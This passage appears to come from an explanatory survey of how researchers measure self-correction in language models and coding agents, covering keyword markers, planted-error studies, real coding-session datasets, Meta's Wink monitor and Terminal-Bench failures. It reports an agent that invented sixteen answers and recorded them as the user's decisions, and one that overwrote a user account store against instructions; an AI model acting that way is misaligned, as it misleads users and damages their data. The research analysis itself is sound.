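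The formula leaves out changes from one wrong answer to another, which look like any other revision without an answer key. If the model in the table also changed 15% of its wrong answers to different wrong ones, repairs would make up 46% of all changes at p = 20%, instead of 56%.

C and F also depend on what triggered the revision. Correct code seldom fails a sound test, so an agent that revises only after failed tests will rarely break correct code. An agent that rereads everything it writes has many more chances to break it. A study should calculate the rates separately for each kind of trigger.

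### How much a phrase reveals

To find out whether a phrase is a useful marker, divide its frequency after errors by its frequency elsewhere. Statisticians call this a likelihood ratio. Suppose researchers check 1,000 of a model's answers, find 200 wrong and 800 right, and then look at what the model wrote after each:

| | "Let me double-check" | "I misread the file" |
|---|---|---|
| After the 200 wrong answers | 60 (30%) | 24 (12%) |
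| After the 800 right answers | 200 (25%) | 8 (1%) |
| Ratio | 1.2 | 12 |
| Share of uses that follow an error | 23% | 75% |

"Let me double-check" appears after more errors than "I misread the file" does, 60 compared with 24, but it's close to useless as a marker of error. An answer followed by it has a 23% chance of being wrong, compared with 20% for an answer picked at random. "I misread the file" doesn't appear after most errors, but when it does appear, the answer before it is usually wrong.

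A phrase also becomes a less reliable sign of an error as a model makes fewer errors. Multiplying the odds of an error by the ratio gives the odds once the phrase has appeared. If 20% of answers are wrong, the odds are 1 to 4, and a ratio of 12 raises them to 3 to 1, or a 75% chance of an error. If 5% are wrong, the odds start at 1 to 19, and the same ratio raises the chance to only 39%.

There is no natural cutoff for "much rarer". As a rough human comparison, Levelt's speakers used an editing phrase about 2.2 times as often when repairing an outright error as when making a correct description more apt. Researchers can set a threshold to suit their study's purpose, as long as they do so before looking at the results.

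The comparison should hold the trigger fixed. Agents may well write "I see the problem" after almost any failed test, including tests that failed before they touched the code. If tests fail more often after bad edits, the phrase will also appear more often after bad edits, even if the agent is only reacting to the failed test. Comparing failures the agent caused with failures it didn't cause removes this effect. Apologies in chat raise a similar problem, because many follow a user's complaint.

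### Keyword lists

The easiest way to find candidate corrections is to search for fixed words. In *From Emergence to Control*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) count a response as self-reflective if it contains any of 17 terms, including "wait", "recheck", "reconsider", "think again" and "try again". They applied the list to a small model's answers to MATH500, a set of 500 competition math problems. The model had been trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model (one trained to write out long reasoning before it answers). Of the 17 terms, "wait" alone accounted for about 97.2% of the reflections they detected.

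By that rule, almost every response from this model contained a reflection, compared with 0.6% of responses from the model it was trained from. A marker that appears in nearly every response can't separate responses with errors from those without. It might still work on shorter stretches of text, but someone would have to measure its ratio there.

The hits are mixed in one of Zhu and colleagues' examples, where only the first "wait" looks like a real correction. The model has to convert the point (0, 3) to polar coordinates. It tries to divide 3 by 0, writes "Wait, division by zero?" and changes its method. After reaching the right answer, it writes "wait" twice more while it checks, and gives the same answer.

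In another example, the model without the special training responds to a problem about a number sequence. One numbered step begins with "Reconsider", which the paper presents as spontaneous self-reflection. The keyword search finds this response, but the model never reaches the right answer, 504, and ends with 2.

Other researchers use different lists. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, built a list from the words that the model QwQ-32B used most often in 32 runs on a maths competition. It includes "hmm" and "double-check" as well as common words such as "but", "now", "other" and "any". They also matched parts of words, so they had to remove accidental hits such as "Ohio" for "oh". Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, counts seven markers, including "No", "Hold on" and "However". "Wait" is the only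 term on all three lists, so the same transcripts could yield very different counts.

Coding sessions also produce false matches. A search for "wait" can match `await`, a command in several programming languages, and agents often say they will wait for a server to start. "Try again" appears in many error messages. A search should cover only the model's prose and match whole words, but it will still miss corrections made without comment or phrased in words that aren't on the list. Zhu and colleagues mention "I might have made a mistake" as a sign of reflection, but their list would miss it unless a listed word was nearby.

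Keyword counts are especially risky for comparing models, because training affects how often a model uses the keywords. Tsui counted his seven markers in public training datasets. The median example had none in ordinary instruction data, but the medians were 30 and 170 in two datasets of reasoning models' outputs. A model trained on such outputs will probably write "wait" more often than other models, even if it doesn't make or correct more errors.

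### Second looks that rarely change the answer

Nearly all the experiments below use maths problems, planted errors or both, and most of the models date from 2024 and 2025. The experiments' rates shouldn't be applied to real coding sessions, where a task may have many acceptable solutions and tests can reveal a fault.

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied what reasoning models do after reaching an answer but before committing to it. They collected 3,427 responses from each of eight models on five sets of maths problems. A language model marked every possible answer stated in the responses, and a program checked whether each was right. In a sample of 100 responses, human readers accepted 94% of the 426 marked answers.

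The text between two successive answers counts as a reflection, and there are five kinds:

- right, then right again;
- wrong, then the same wrong answer;
- wrong, then right;
- wrong, then a different wrong answer;
- right, then wrong.

More than 90% of the reflections repeated the earlier answer, whether it was right or wrong. For most models, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first answer made up 16.8% to 47.8% of all tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

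The 2% figure is the share of all reflections that were corrective, so it isn't a correction rate. Many reflections follow right answers, which have nothing to correct. Even a model that corrected every mistake would have a low share of corrective reflections if it was usually right the first time and then checked its answer repeatedly. Kang and colleagues report a figure closer to C for ten models they trained themselves. After a wrong answer, the next answer was right 3.6% to 5.9% of the time.

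These second looks still have some value. When Kang and colleagues stopped the model Qwen3-8B at its first answer, its average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%. About 19% of the shortened responses were wrong, and letting the model continue reasoning reduced those errors by a net of about a fifth, after counting any right answers it made wrong.

The study also covers only corrections of complete answers. A model that drops a minus sign and restores it before stating any answer has corrected itself, but the study doesn't count this as a reflection. The total number of self-corrections is therefore probably higher than the study's count.

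Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *FoE*, were harsher about second looks. The title stands for "forest of errors", their picture of how one mistake leads to others. They compared the first full solution in a response with the alternatives the model wrote afterwards. Excluding cases where both were right, the later solutions corrected a wrong result in 0.9% to 7.1% of cases and replaced a right result with a wrong one in 13.0% to 21.2%, depending on the model and benchmark. For Qwen3-8B on the 2025 AIME, a hard maths competition, the figures were 5.4% and 15.5%, so only about a quarter of the changes between right and wrong were corrections.

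That is hard to reconcile with Kang and colleagues' results for the same model and competition, where stopping at the first answer lowered accuracy from 70.8% to 65.0%. One possible explanation is that a model can write a bad alternative and still return to its earlier answer at the end. Kang and colleagues' comparison more directly measures the effect on the answer a user receives.

Jiang and colleagues also inserted messages into Qwen3-8B's reasoning that signalled an early error, and sorted its responses into three types. In a true correction, the model found the error and fixed it. In a refusal, it denied the error or left it alone. In a fake correction, it changed the wording but kept reasoning from the same mistake.

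| | First solution | Later solutions |
|---|---|---|
| True correction | 67.1% | 4.7% |
| Fake correction | 32.4% | 64.2% |
| Refusal | 0.5% | 31.1% |

(The 4.7% is the remainder after subtracting the two published figures for later solutions.) These are prompted corrections, so the table doesn't show how often the model would notice such errors unaided. It does show that a changed sentence isn't enough evidence of a correction, because in about a third of the cases in the first solution, the text changed and the error stayed. Someone who compared only the two versions of the sentence might have counted a repair without seeing that the model still used the wrong result in the following steps.

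### Errors in a model's own text

A model may leave an error in place because it lacks the knowledge to correct it, or because it has the knowledge but doesn't apply it. Tsui separated these explanations by putting the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply, which the model then continues. For example, if a user writes that 1 + 1 is 3, a model may explain that it is 2, but if the same sentence is in the model's own reply, the model may stop there without correcting it.

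He calls the difference the self-correction blind spot and defines it as

1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message).

One model in the paper reached the right answer 36.3% of the time when the error was in its own reply and 55.6% of the time when the error was in the user's message. Its blind spot was therefore 1 − 0.363/0.556, or about 35%. A blind spot of 0% would mean the model did equally well in both cases.

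Tsui tested models on 286 trivial questions, 1,313 school maths problems with errors written by another model, and 448 problems with errors from real model solutions. The average blind spot was 64.5% across 14 openly available models without reasoning training. It was also large in two commercial models, at 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. In reasoning models it was small, and sometimes slightly negative.

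Tsui points out that the size of the effect doesn't show how often models miss their own errors in real use. He planted the errors to make sure the models could often fix them. He also collected errors that models had made themselves and missed, and presented them again as if they came from the user. The models then caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models could have fixed those errors the first time but didn't, and they may have lacked the knowledge to fix the rest.

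Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, are more optimistic. They had seven models each write the first 100 tokens of a solution. Another model then inserted an error, such as changing 1.5 to 15 or multiplication to division, and the original model continued from the altered text as if it had written it. In one case, the error raised a worker's overtime rate from 1.2 to 1.5 times normal pay. Llama 3.3 70B calculated with 1.5, then noticed that the problem gave 1.2 and corrected the rate.

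The table shows the share of school maths problems that four of the models solved:

| Model | No inserted error | Error in its own opening | Error in another model's opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4% | 89.3% | 87.0% |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2% | 66.4% | 24.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% | 46.4% |
| Command R7B | 88.0% | 10.8% | 8.8% |

Unlike R1 and QwQ, Llama 3.3 70B was not trained as a reasoning model, but it still recovered in more than 40% of cases. The three smallest models reached the right answer only about 9% to 16% of the time. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that the inserted errors may be unusually easy to spot, since some contradict the wording of the problem. They also graded only the final answer, so a model that worked around an error without mentioning it would count as having recovered.

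The results from Tsui and from Silver and colleagues are closer than their conclusions suggest. Both tested Llama 3.3 70B on planted errors in school maths problems, and in both it fixed some but missed more than half of those it should have been able to fix. They also agree that reasoning models do much better.

Planted errors will probably give higher correction rates than the errors that models make in real sessions, because a planted error is often one that the model would never have made and can easily recognise. A model gives a wrong first answer after reasoning at length and noticing nothing wrong, so the error tends to be one that it finds hard to see. This would explain why R1 recovers from nearly all planted errors, while Kang and colleagues found that reasoning models, including a later version of R1, rarely overturn their own first answers. A failed test may narrow the gap between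 planted and real errors, because it gives the agent information that it didn't have when it made the mistake.

### Removing and adding "wait"

If words such as "wait" were essential to self-correction, models that couldn't write them should do worse. Wang and colleagues tested this by blocking every word on their list while the model was writing, so it had to continue with a different word.

Three models trained mainly by reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers, kept most of their accuracy. On the 2025 AIME, QwQ-32B went from 66.7% to 68.0%, Phi4-Reasoning-Plus from 59.3% to 62.7%, and Qwen3-32B from 66.7% to 64.4%. Their reasoning became 14% to 31% shorter. The competition has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points, and differences this small may be noise.

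Some checking continued even when the words were blocked. In one problem, Qwen3-32B still discarded a false solution and tested its answer in both original equations. When the words were allowed, it worked through essentially the same algebra five times, with remarks such as "let me check again" in between. A keyword search would have found much more self-correction in the repetitive version.

Removing the words hurt accuracy more in smaller Qwen3 models trained to imitate a larger model's reasoning. Their accuracy fell by more than 5 points on the 2024 AIME and more than 12 on the 2025 AIME. Wang and colleagues think removing the words disrupts a pattern these models depend on. The list of removed words also includes "check", "verify" and "but", so the experiment can't show how much of the loss came from removing "wait".

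Tsui did the opposite, adding "Wait" after the planted error in the model's own reply and letting the model continue. This reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-32B reached the right answer 79.3% of the time, up from 4.5%.

So adding "Wait" can lead to real corrections, at least in models that don't normally check themselves. But in every item behind these figures, Tsui added it where he knew there was an error, so the figures don't measure F, the share of right answers that a model would change to wrong ones after the same prompt. The corrections also aren't spontaneous, since the model didn't produce the "Wait" itself.

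Training can also teach a model the words of self-correction, but that doesn't guarantee better corrections. Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included errors and their correction, and its blind spot shrank by 76.0%. Kang and colleagues trained models of similar size on reasoning examples, varying the share of problems with a repaired answer from none to all, and found no clear difference in how often the models fixed their own answers. These results are compatible, because even Kang's examples without repairs contained many rechecks of correct answers. Learning to recheck answers may help models correct themselves, although seeing more successful repairs adds little.

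In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked models for simple explanations, such as how to calculate a probability, while altering the models' internal activity to favour an unrelated subject. They observed models restarting their answers unprompted. In one response, Llama 3.3 70B began to explain probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying positions, wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and started again, this time mostly on topic.

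The model restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered responses. In 3.8%, it restarted and got a higher score from a language model that graded each attempt. The four smaller models restarted and improved in fewer than 1%. Without steering, there were no restarts in 7,892 trials, so in this setting the wording easily meets the condition of being much rarer where there was no error.

It is less good at showing whether the change removes the error. Only about half of Llama 3.3 70B's restarts led to a higher score, and a second attempt that differed from the first only by chance could also score higher about half the time. A higher score also doesn't mean that the response was fully repaired. The second explanation of probability scored 75 out of 100, up from 0, but still included a law from optics.

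Some evidence suggests that successful restarts involve more than luck. McKenzie and colleagues took 447 of them and had the steered model continue from different openings. It scored 8.7 with no opening text, 30.4 after on-topic text of matching length, and 54.5 after the text it had written following its own restart. However, they had picked cases in which the restart worked, which favours the last score.

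The model seems to restart in response to the text itself. When an unsteered copy was given the off-topic opening as if it had written it, it restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases and succeeded in about 95% of those. Steering reduced both rates. In the matching comparison, the steered model restarted in only 2% to 3% of cases and succeeded in about half of those.

Telling Llama 3.3 70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic raised the share of responses with a restart from 7.4% to 31.7%, but about half of the restarts succeeded either way. Llama 3.1 8B also restarted more often after training on invented examples of self-correction, so more of its responses improved, but each restart was no more likely to work. Someone counting "wait, that's not right" in its transcripts would mistake these more frequent attempts for greater skill at self-correction.

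## What real coding sessions show

In records of real coding work, most of the corrections researchers have counted came after a developer complained. The researchers also found most of the errors through complaints, so their figures describe prompted corrections much better than spontaneous ones.

### Who resolves a breakdown

Tang and colleagues searched 20,574 sessions for breakdowns between developers and agents, using GPT-5.4 as a judge in three passes. The judge first listed possible breakdowns in each session, with quotations as evidence. It then discarded those that the quotations didn't support, which left 16,118 of 29,896. Finally, it labelled each remaining breakdown, noting among other things whether anyone had resolved it and, if so, who.

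Most of these episodes aren't coding bugs. In 38% the agent broke an explicit instruction, and in 27% it misread what the developer wanted. Only 18% involve faulty code. (An episode can have more than one of these labels.)

| | All sessions | Code editor | Command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes with a visible resolution | 9.33% | 8.38% | 11.08% |
| Of those, agent corrected itself | 2.99% | 2.40% | 3.82% |
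| Of those, agent fixed it after pushback | 91.49% | 90.29% | 93.16% |
| Of those, developer took over | 5.52% | 7.31% | 3.02% |

The 9.33% in the first row represents 1,504 episodes. Based on the percentages, agents resolved 45 of them unaided and 1,376 after pushback, and developers took over in the other 83. The self-correction rate looks higher on the command line than in editors, but there were only 24 self-corrections on the command line and 21 in editors, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

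In the remaining 90.67% of episodes, the log doesn't show the outcome. The judge had to choose "unknown" unless the log contained a clear sign of a fix, and developers are more likely to report a failure than to confirm a success. Many of these episodes may therefore have ended well.

In some sessions, the agent admits an error but the transcript doesn't show a repair. In one, a developer wanted help setting up passwordless login, and the agent made a configuration change that replaced the project's store of user accounts. The developer complained, with a lot of swearing, that this had destroyed user data and that the agent's next change would have deleted the store again. The agent agreed and wrote, "I need to STOP touching the User Pool configuration entirely." The developer reverted the code and told the agent to stop implementing and plan a safe recovery. The agent had plainly recognised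 its mistake, but the judge labelled the outcome unknown.

### Why 2.99% is not a self-correction rate

Tang and colleagues aimed to record only breakdowns that developers objected to, so their method doesn't count breakdowns that were repaired silently. They also told the judge to ignore failures in work the agent took on without being asked.

Suppose agents make 1,000 errors and fix 600 of them before handing the work back. Developers object to 100 of the remaining 400, and the agents then fix 80 of those. The agents corrected 60% of their errors spontaneously, but a search for objections would find only the 100 episodes where developers objected and none of the 600 self-corrections.

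The same problem affects the 91.49% that Tang and colleagues report in their abstract as the share of visible resolutions that still require explicit correction by the user. The figure is accurate for the episodes they collected, but most of those episodes are in the data because a developer objected, so unsurprisingly the fix usually came after an objection. The figure doesn't show that agents need a person to catch nine errors in ten.

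Two details of the method make silent repairs even harder to see. The judge could label an episode self-corrected only if the agent fixed the problem on a later turn, where a turn is one user message or one agent reply, including all the actions in that reply. Read strictly, this rule excludes an agent that breaks two tests and fixes them within a single reply. The researchers also cut the middle out of long agent turns, where a failed test and its repair will often fall. The length limit for a turn ranged from 5,000 characters in short sessions to 500 in very long ones.

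Given these rules, it's odd that any self-corrected episodes exist. The paper doesn't explain how they got in, but the prompts in its appendix suggest an answer:

1. The first prompt asks for a description of the developer's correction "if visible", so the judge can submit an episode without one.
2. The second prompt lists the kinds of claim to discard when there is no pushback. They concern the developer's unstated intentions, actions that the developer didn't request, and the agent's style of collaboration. A broken explicit instruction isn't on the list.
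3. The third prompt then offers "agent self-corrected" as a label for fixes made without explicit pushback.

For example, a developer might tell an agent to leave a settings file alone. The agent edits it anyway, then says in its next message that it shouldn't have and restores the file. That episode could pass all three stages even though nobody complained. If most of the 45 cases are like this, the judge could recognise most of the errors by comparing the agent's actions with a written instruction.

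A mild reaction from the user might also lead to the label. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026), by the Transluce Docent Team, describes an agent that was supposed to interview a user about a project and record the answers. Its tool for asking questions was broken and returned an empty acknowledgement sixteen times. The agent invented an answer each time, wrote the answers up as the user's decisions and committed the file. The user then asked, with some confusion, where the answers had come from, and the agent admitted it had made them up.

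The user had only asked a question, much like Roger's "He is?". That question still prompted the withdrawal, but a judge looking for explicit pushback might call it self-correction.

### Errors that the shell exposes

How often agents correct their own errors depends heavily on the type of error. Tang and colleagues use the term "operational execution error" for a malformed command, a wrong path or a command meant for a different operating system. They found these errors in only 2.87% of episodes, but report that agents corrected 20.21% of them on their own.

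The 20.21% must be a share of operational errors with a visible resolution, not of all operational errors. There are about 463 operational-error episodes, and 20.21% of them would be about 94, more than twice the 45 self-corrections in the whole dataset. The same applies to the paper's figure that developers took over in 13.33% of episodes where the agent did more than they had asked. As a share of all such episodes, that would be about 219 takeovers, but the dataset contains only 83.

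The smallest whole numbers that give 20.21% are 19 out of 94. If those are the real counts, operational errors account for about 3% of episodes but 42% of self-corrections. In all other resolved episodes, the agent corrected itself only 1.8% of the time. (The other possible counts would make the difference larger.)

Tang and colleagues suggest that agents correct these errors more often because the shell, the program that runs typed commands, exposes them immediately. The agent gets an error message, which often includes the cause, and may only need to retype one line. But if a developer asks for a minimal change and the agent rewrites half the module, every command may succeed, and only the developer can see that something is wrong.

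Even 20.21% is probably too low for operational errors in general. When an agent mistypes a path and immediately corrects it, the developer has little reason to comment, so the repair won't enter the data. The data include only episodes that caused enough trouble for the judge to notice.

At least one of these fixes counts as prompted only because the developer relayed an error message. The developer had asked for a deployment, and the agent joined two commands with `&&`, which the developer's version of PowerShell, a Windows shell, doesn't accept. After the developer passed on the error, the agent ran the commands separately, and the judge labelled this a fix after pushback.

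Test failures can reach the agent in the same way. Another developer asked for more thorough tests, and the agent wrote one that expected a function to return 1961. The developer ran it and pasted back the failure, which showed that the function had returned 1936. The agent could have found the mismatch by running the test itself first.

This may help explain why faulty code appears in 22.89% of episodes from editors but only 8.49% of those from the command line. Perhaps agents on the command line run more of their code and fix faults before the developer sees them. But the two groups also differ in their agents and tasks, and Tang and colleagues warn against treating such gaps as effects of the setting. Broken instructions are also much more common in command-line episodes, which would lower the share of other problems.

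Agents don't always correct errors that are exposed to them. The broken question tool returned sixteen empty answers, and the agent carried on each time, though an empty answer is much easier to overlook than an error message.

Fixing a command in one session does not prevent the same kind of error in the next. Tang and colleagues compared consecutive sessions in the same repository that both contained a breakdown. After an operational error in the first session, another in the second was 4.1 times as likely as usual, a larger increase than for any other type of breakdown. An agent may work around a missing program or wrong path without fixing the setup, so the next session starts with the same problem.

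### How much code agents overwrite

SWE-chat records edits as well as conversation, so researchers can look for repairs even when the developer doesn't complain. Baumann and colleagues replayed the agents' edits in order and marked each line as old or written by the agent. They then compared the result with the code the developer committed.

In the September 2026 version, 59.4% of the lines that agents wrote survived into a commit. Developers deleted 29.8%, and agents overwrote 8.1% themselves. The small remainder, about 3%, consists of lines that developers overwrote. (The paper also says that 65.4% of agents' lines survived if lines they had already overwritten are left out. Dividing 59.4 by 65.4 implies that agents overwrote about 9%, slightly more than the 8.1% in the breakdown.)

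Baumann and colleagues note, without giving a figure, that agents typically overwrite their code after pushback, so the 8.1% doesn't measure self-correction. If they are right, spontaneous repairs account for less than half of the overwritten lines, and some of the rest will be tidying or unfinished drafts.

The share of overwritten lines isn't an upper limit on self-correction either, because a correction rate counts errors rather than lines. An agent can fix a serious bug by changing one character, or rewrite 200 lines to rename a variable. If an agent wrote 1,000 lines with ten one-line bugs and fixed them all, it would have overwritten 1% of its code and corrected 100% of its bugs.

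The method also treats code as old once it is committed, so if an agent commits a bug and fixes it in the next commit, the fix doesn't count as self-overwriting. Agents that commit often will therefore seem to rewrite less of their work. The figures cover the 47.7% of sessions that the researchers could match clearly to commits.

Agents overwrote 6.2% of their lines in sessions where they wrote at least 99% of the committed code, compared with 9.3% in sessions where the human contributed more. This could mean that agents working alone made fewer errors, or that nobody asked them to redo work. Telling these explanations apart would require checking what came just before each rewrite.

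### How often users object

In SWE-chat's Claude Code sessions, users pushed back in 45.7% of turns and interrupted the agent in another 4.5%, for a total of 50.2%. At first sight, the agent seems to get something wrong in about half of turns.

But pushback includes changes of mind, such as "on second thought, skip the tests", one of the examples Baumann and colleagues gave their judge. The 45.7% therefore measures how often users redirect the agent, and an unknown share of those redirections is due to errors.

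The rate of user objections in the two large studies depends heavily on how objections are defined. Tang and colleagues report 0.051 breakdowns per user turn, or about one in 20 turns, in command-line sessions, many of which come from an earlier version of SWE-chat. Baumann and colleagues find pushback in nearly one turn in two. Tang's group recorded only breakdowns that materially impeded the developer, and they could combine several complaints about one problem into a single episode. Dividing corrections by user objections could therefore give a rate nine times higher with one definition than with the other.

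Pushback also varies with the subject of the work. Baumann and colleagues grouped prompts by topic and found pushback rates of 74% in two groups. One was about the visible parts of an application, and the other came mostly from a single repository. An agent usually can't learn from shell output that a button is in the wrong place, so users have to point it out. Users may also change their minds more often about a page's appearance than about a database query.

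Users usually push back after the agent has ended its turn by itself, with any fault still uncorrected. Interruptions are too rare to explain most of the objections, which partly settles the worry that impatient users cut agents off before they can correct themselves. The agent might still have found the fault in a later turn if the user had not objected first.

Agents can also fail to correct their mistakes when prompted. In one session, an agent repeatedly changed the wrong animation setting even though the user kept correcting it. Baumann and colleagues attribute this to the agent not checking its assumptions before editing. An LLM judge gave the session 10 out of 100 for success.

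Companies that make agents can see far more sessions than outside researchers can. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions, including 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns in Claude Code. Claude sorted the reasons for both. Users most often interrupted to provide missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions). This category combines agent mistakes with cases where the agent lacked information that only the user had. Another 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

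When Claude Code stopped by itself, it most often did so to offer a choice between approaches (35%) or to gather diagnostic information or test results (21%). Admitting or repairing an error isn't among the common reasons. Some of the requests for test results may have exposed its own mistakes, but the category doesn't show whether they did. An agent can also fix a mistake without stopping, which a list of reasons for stopping would miss.

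Anthropic also found that experience changes how people supervise an agent. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%. Experienced users were more likely to let the agent act without approving each step. New users can reject a bad command before it runs, while experienced users let it run and step in afterwards, so their sessions contain more opportunities for correction by the agent and the user. The same model could therefore have different correction rates with new and experienced users.

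Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session among Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3, and Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Better self-correction may have contributed, but so might fewer initial errors, and these figures don't show how much each contributed.

### Recovery after a warning

A supervising program can object before the user does. Nanda, Maddila and colleagues (2026), in *Wink*, describe one that watches coding agents at Meta, where thousands of developers use them. Every few steps, Wink sends the trajectory so far to a language model, which looks for three kinds of misbehaviour:

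- **Specification drift:** the agent ignores an instruction or makes changes that nobody requested.
- **Reasoning problems:** the agent goes round in a loop, for example by rereading the same file or repeatedly failing to fix an error that it introduced.
- **Tool call failures:** the agent keeps using a tool wrongly, or ignores the fact that a call has failed.

In a sample of nearly 43,000 trajectories from before the warnings began, Meta's classifiers found at least one of these problems in about 29%. Tool call failures appeared in 14% and loops in 5%. These are useful figures for self-correction because both categories concern agents that failed to put something right. They also temper the earlier finding about operational errors. Agents may correct many bad commands after one error message, but in about one trajectory in seven they kept getting a tool wrong. (Turning this into a correction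 rate would require the number of tool mistakes that agents fixed promptly, which the classifiers didn't count.)

When Wink finds a problem, it adds advice to the agent's conversation. In one case, a developer asked the agent to use a code-review tool in its thorough mode, but the agent began collecting and reading the changes by hand. Wink pointed this out, and the agent ran the tool and finished the review.

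The developer can't see these messages. An exported transcript of only the visible conversation would show an agent changing course for no apparent reason, and a researcher would probably count the change as spontaneous. Anyone studying such transcripts needs to know whether a program like Wink was running and whether the transcripts include its messages.

Nanda and colleagues examined 10,554 trajectories in which Wink had intervened. An LLM judge read the next 15 steps and decided whether the agent had recovered:

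| | One warning | Several warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning problems | 94.29% | 73.78% |
| Tool call failures | 91.63% | 87.92% |
| Specification drift | 87.83% | 78.52% |
| All | 90.93% | 79.07% |

The split between the columns inflates the paper's headline result of 90.93%, because an agent that ignores its first warning is likely to get a second, which moves it to the other column. The recovery rate across both columns is 84.9%.

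Recovery is also a lower standard than correction. The judge required the agent to stop misbehaving and make clear progress. If an agent kept rereading an unchanged file, stopping corrects the problem. But an agent that edited the wrong file could meet that standard by moving on to the right one without undoing the unwanted edit.

The recovery rates also don't show how many agents needed the warning, because they had no comparison group. Nanda and colleagues noticed that when a warning came late, the agent had sometimes already recovered on its own. The study would still count those recoveries as successes for Wink.

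In a separate experiment, Wink checked one random set of trajectories for misbehaviour without giving advice, and found some in 18.61% of its checks. In another set, where it also gave advice, the figure was 15.14%, about a fifth lower. A larger drop would seem likely if almost no agent could recover without a warning. However, the comparison is rough, because each check covers the whole trajectory so far, and the detector might flag a mistake that the agent has already dealt with.

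The strongest evidence comes from a 15-day trial that split live traffic in half. With Wink switched on, the share of tool calls that failed fell from 5.29% to 5.07%, and the number of times engineers had to step in fell by 4.2% per session. Sessions also used 5.3% fewer tokens. So the warnings did help, but much less than a 90% recovery rate might suggest. (Many sessions never triggered a warning, which dilutes the average.)

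Four members of the team read a random sample of trajectories to find out why some agents didn't recover. The agent ignored the advice in 37% of the failures and ended the task too early in 22%. Faults in the editor or tools accounted for 19%, and hard merge conflicts, where two sets of changes to the same code clash, accounted for 11%. The remaining 11% were false negatives, which the paper attributes to agents misjudging their own state.

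Among the recoveries, 39% involved getting out of a loop, and 17% involved Wink supplying the right arguments for a tool. Another 26% came after a reminder of the original task with an updated plan. But advice about drifting from the task sometimes led the agent to stop and ask the developer what to do, which added a user turn.

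## What recorded benchmark runs show

In real sessions, researchers found most errors because a developer complained. Benchmark runs offer another way to find errors, because they check the agent's finished work on a task with tests the agent can't see or run. If a test fails, the agent left an error behind, whether or not a user would have noticed it. Researchers can therefore count the errors the agent left uncorrected as well as those it corrected.

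Hidden tests give only a partial record of an agent's errors. They check the code as it stands when they run, so they miss errors the agent has already repaired. A failed test at the end of a run also doesn't show which step introduced the error. Researchers can fill these gaps by reading the run step by step or by testing the code at several points during a long task.

Benchmark runs have no real user, and nobody needs the task done. Badertdinov and Golubev (2026) compared 143,209 benchmark runs in *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*. They warn that models may recognise the test setting, so the patterns they found may not carry over to real use.

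An agent's correction rate at one setting may not hold at another. When Badertdinov and Golubev raised the reasoning effort of Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code from the lowest level to the highest they tried, the share of runs in which it inspected its changes after the last edit rose from 12.7% to 66.8%. The share of tasks an agent solves is also no substitute for its correction rate. Of 60 pairs of agents that solved almost the same share of tasks, 58 differed on at least three of six measures of how they worked, such as how often they ran tests.

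### When runs go wrong

*Failure as a Process* traces errors through 1,794 runs on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark in which agents complete tasks by typing commands. The runs cover 89 tasks, three scaffolds and seven models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Agents succeeded in 610 runs and failed in 1,184. For each failed run, a language model drafted the labels, then two people read the run and decided the final labels. All seven models date from 2025, so current models may have different rates.

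The researchers marked three points in each failed run:

- **Decisive error:** the agent makes the mistake that eventually causes the failure. The median is step 7.
- **Loss of recoverability:** from here on, the agent never gets back on course. The median is about step 12.
- **First visible sign:** some output shows that something is wrong. The median is about step 16.

The median failed run lasted 27 steps, so the decisive error usually came early. Within a run, agents had a median of one step to repair it, although the difference between the medians is about five steps. They had no steps to repair it in 39% of failed runs and more than ten in 239 runs.

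The second point is a judgement in hindsight. The researchers call these runs unrecoverable because they saw no recovery, but another attempt from the same step might have succeeded. Restarting the agent from that step many times would show how often it can recover.

### A silent failure

In one run, GPT-5 had to build a website in a Git repository. At step 2 it searched for the repository and used `cd`, the command for changing directory, to move into it. The terminal printed nothing. Since `cd` normally prints nothing when it works, the agent assumed that it was in the repository. In fact it was still in `/app`, the wrong directory. (A likely explanation is that the search found nothing. The command would then have "moved" the agent to the directory it was already in, without an error.)

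The annotators marked step 2 as the decisive error. At step 6, the agent tried to set up a branch, again with no output, and then started building the site in `/app`. The annotators judged that the run became unrecoverable at this step. For the next 16 steps, the agent wrote pages and got no error messages. At step 23, it ran `git add -A` to record its work and got an error saying the directory was not a Git repository.

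Printing the current directory at step 3 would have exposed the mistake. Without that check, the log contains no failed test, revert or error message for 20 steps, so a search for those markers would find nothing.

Git normally prints an error when someone tries to create a branch outside a repository, so the blank output at step 6 is odd. If an error message is missing from the log, the agent had a warning much earlier than the annotators thought. It's also debatable whether the run was beyond repair at step 6. Even at step 23, if the agent could have found the repository, it would have needed only a few commands to move the finished pages there.

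The mistake fits the study's most common cause of decisive errors, a false premise, where the agent acts on an unchecked assumption. False premises account for 30.7% of decisive errors. They belong to a broader category, covering 57.9% of decisive errors, in which the agent had the information it needed but ignored, forgot or misread it.

### Recovery in successful and failed runs

Agents often make mistakes in runs that succeed. In *Failure as a Process*, agents recovered from at least one error in 71% of successful runs and made no visible mistake in the other 29%.

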